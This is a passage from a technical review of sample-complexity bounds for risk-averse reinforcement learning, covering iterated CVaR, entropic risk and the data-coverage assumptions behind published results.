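The problem becomes much easier if α is no larger than p*, the smallest positive transition probability in the environment. The worst fraction α of next states then contains only the worst possible next state, so a learner has to discover which next states are possible but doesn't have to estimate their probabilities. Deng and colleagues show that about SA/p* samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the effective horizon.

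In the same small problem with p* = 1%, their formula gives about 14,000 samples, or 700 per pair, if we set its constant to 1. This is far below 800,000, but the two figures are consistent because the larger one comes from environments that have transitions with probabilities below α. With enough samples, the learner finds an exactly optimal policy, since its only possible error is to miss a next state.

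Data cannot confirm the condition. A transition with a probability of 0.1% would be absent from 700 samples about half the time, leaving the learner with no sign that p* was ten times smaller than assumed. The running log violates the condition if its failures come from a single transition with a probability of about 0.5%, which is below α = 1%.

### Entropic risk has an exponential cost

Entropic risk penalises bad outcomes without choosing a tail level. For a return Z and a risk-aversion parameter β > 0, it is

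−(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βZ)]

Entropic risk approaches the mean as β approaches 0 and the worst possible return as β grows. On a log of 1,000 success/failure episodes with β = 10, the plug-in estimate is 1 with no failures, 0.69 with one and 0.53 with five. Each failure lowers the 1% CVaR by 0.1 until it reaches 0, but the first failure accounts for most of the drop in entropic risk. The entropic risk estimate therefore depends even more than the CVaR estimate on whether the log contains any failures.

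Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, apply this measure again at every step and learn from a fixed data set with a pessimistic penalty. They prove that the number of transitions must be at least of order

(SCT/(β²ε²)) · (e^(βT) + e^(−βT) − 2)

C is a clipped version of the coverage coefficient. It caps the best policy's visit frequency to each state-action pair at 1/S, where S is the number of states. Suppose there are ten states, and the best policy spends half its time on a pair that makes up 5% of the data. The ordinary coefficient is at least 10, but this pair contributes only 2 to the clipped one.

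The exponential factor reflects the extra data that risk aversion requires. The lower bound is 220 times higher at βT = 10 than in the limit β → 0, and 1.2 million times higher at βT = 20. It shows directly how the difficulty depends on the risk parameter, whereas Bahrami and colleagues call the general lower bound by Wang, Lyu and colleagues "not very interpretable".

The upper bound for their algorithm has the same exponential factor, but is larger by a factor of T/d when ε is small, where d is the fraction of the best policy's visits that go to its least-visited state. If that fraction is 1%, dividing by d makes the guarantee require a hundred times as much data. Bahrami and colleagues would like to remove the dependence on d, which comes from bounding the error at the worst state. Some such dependence is hard to avoid with iterated CVaR because the value at the start can depend entirely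 on a state that the agent almost never reaches, as in the chain of three bad moves.

### What the bounds assume about the data

The results differ in how the data arise and in what the learner already knows.

| Result | Source of the data | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Kallus and Sun, static CVaR | The learner runs a new policy in each episode | Known reward distributions; continuous returns for the 1/α rate with several steps |
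| Wang, Lyu and colleagues, static CVaR | Episodes from one unknown behaviour policy | Finite C*; rewards fixed by the state and action |
| Deng and colleagues, iterated CVaR | Equal numbers of independent samples for every pair | Known rewards; a simulator that can start anywhere |
| Bahrami and colleagues, entropic risk | Independent transitions with the behaviour policy's visit frequencies | Known rewards; finite clipped coverage; a best policy that visits every state |

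The setting that Wang, Lyu and colleagues study for static CVaR is the closest to an operator's log. Even there, the operator can't calculate C* from the log, because C* depends on how often the unknown best policy visits each state-action pair. If that policy visits a pair that is absent from the log, C* could be very large or even infinite.

Estimating the tail takes many episodes even with perfect coverage. If the best policy itself had generated the log, C* would be 1, but distinguishing two CVaRs that differ by 0.1 at α = 1% would still take on the order of 10,000 episodes.
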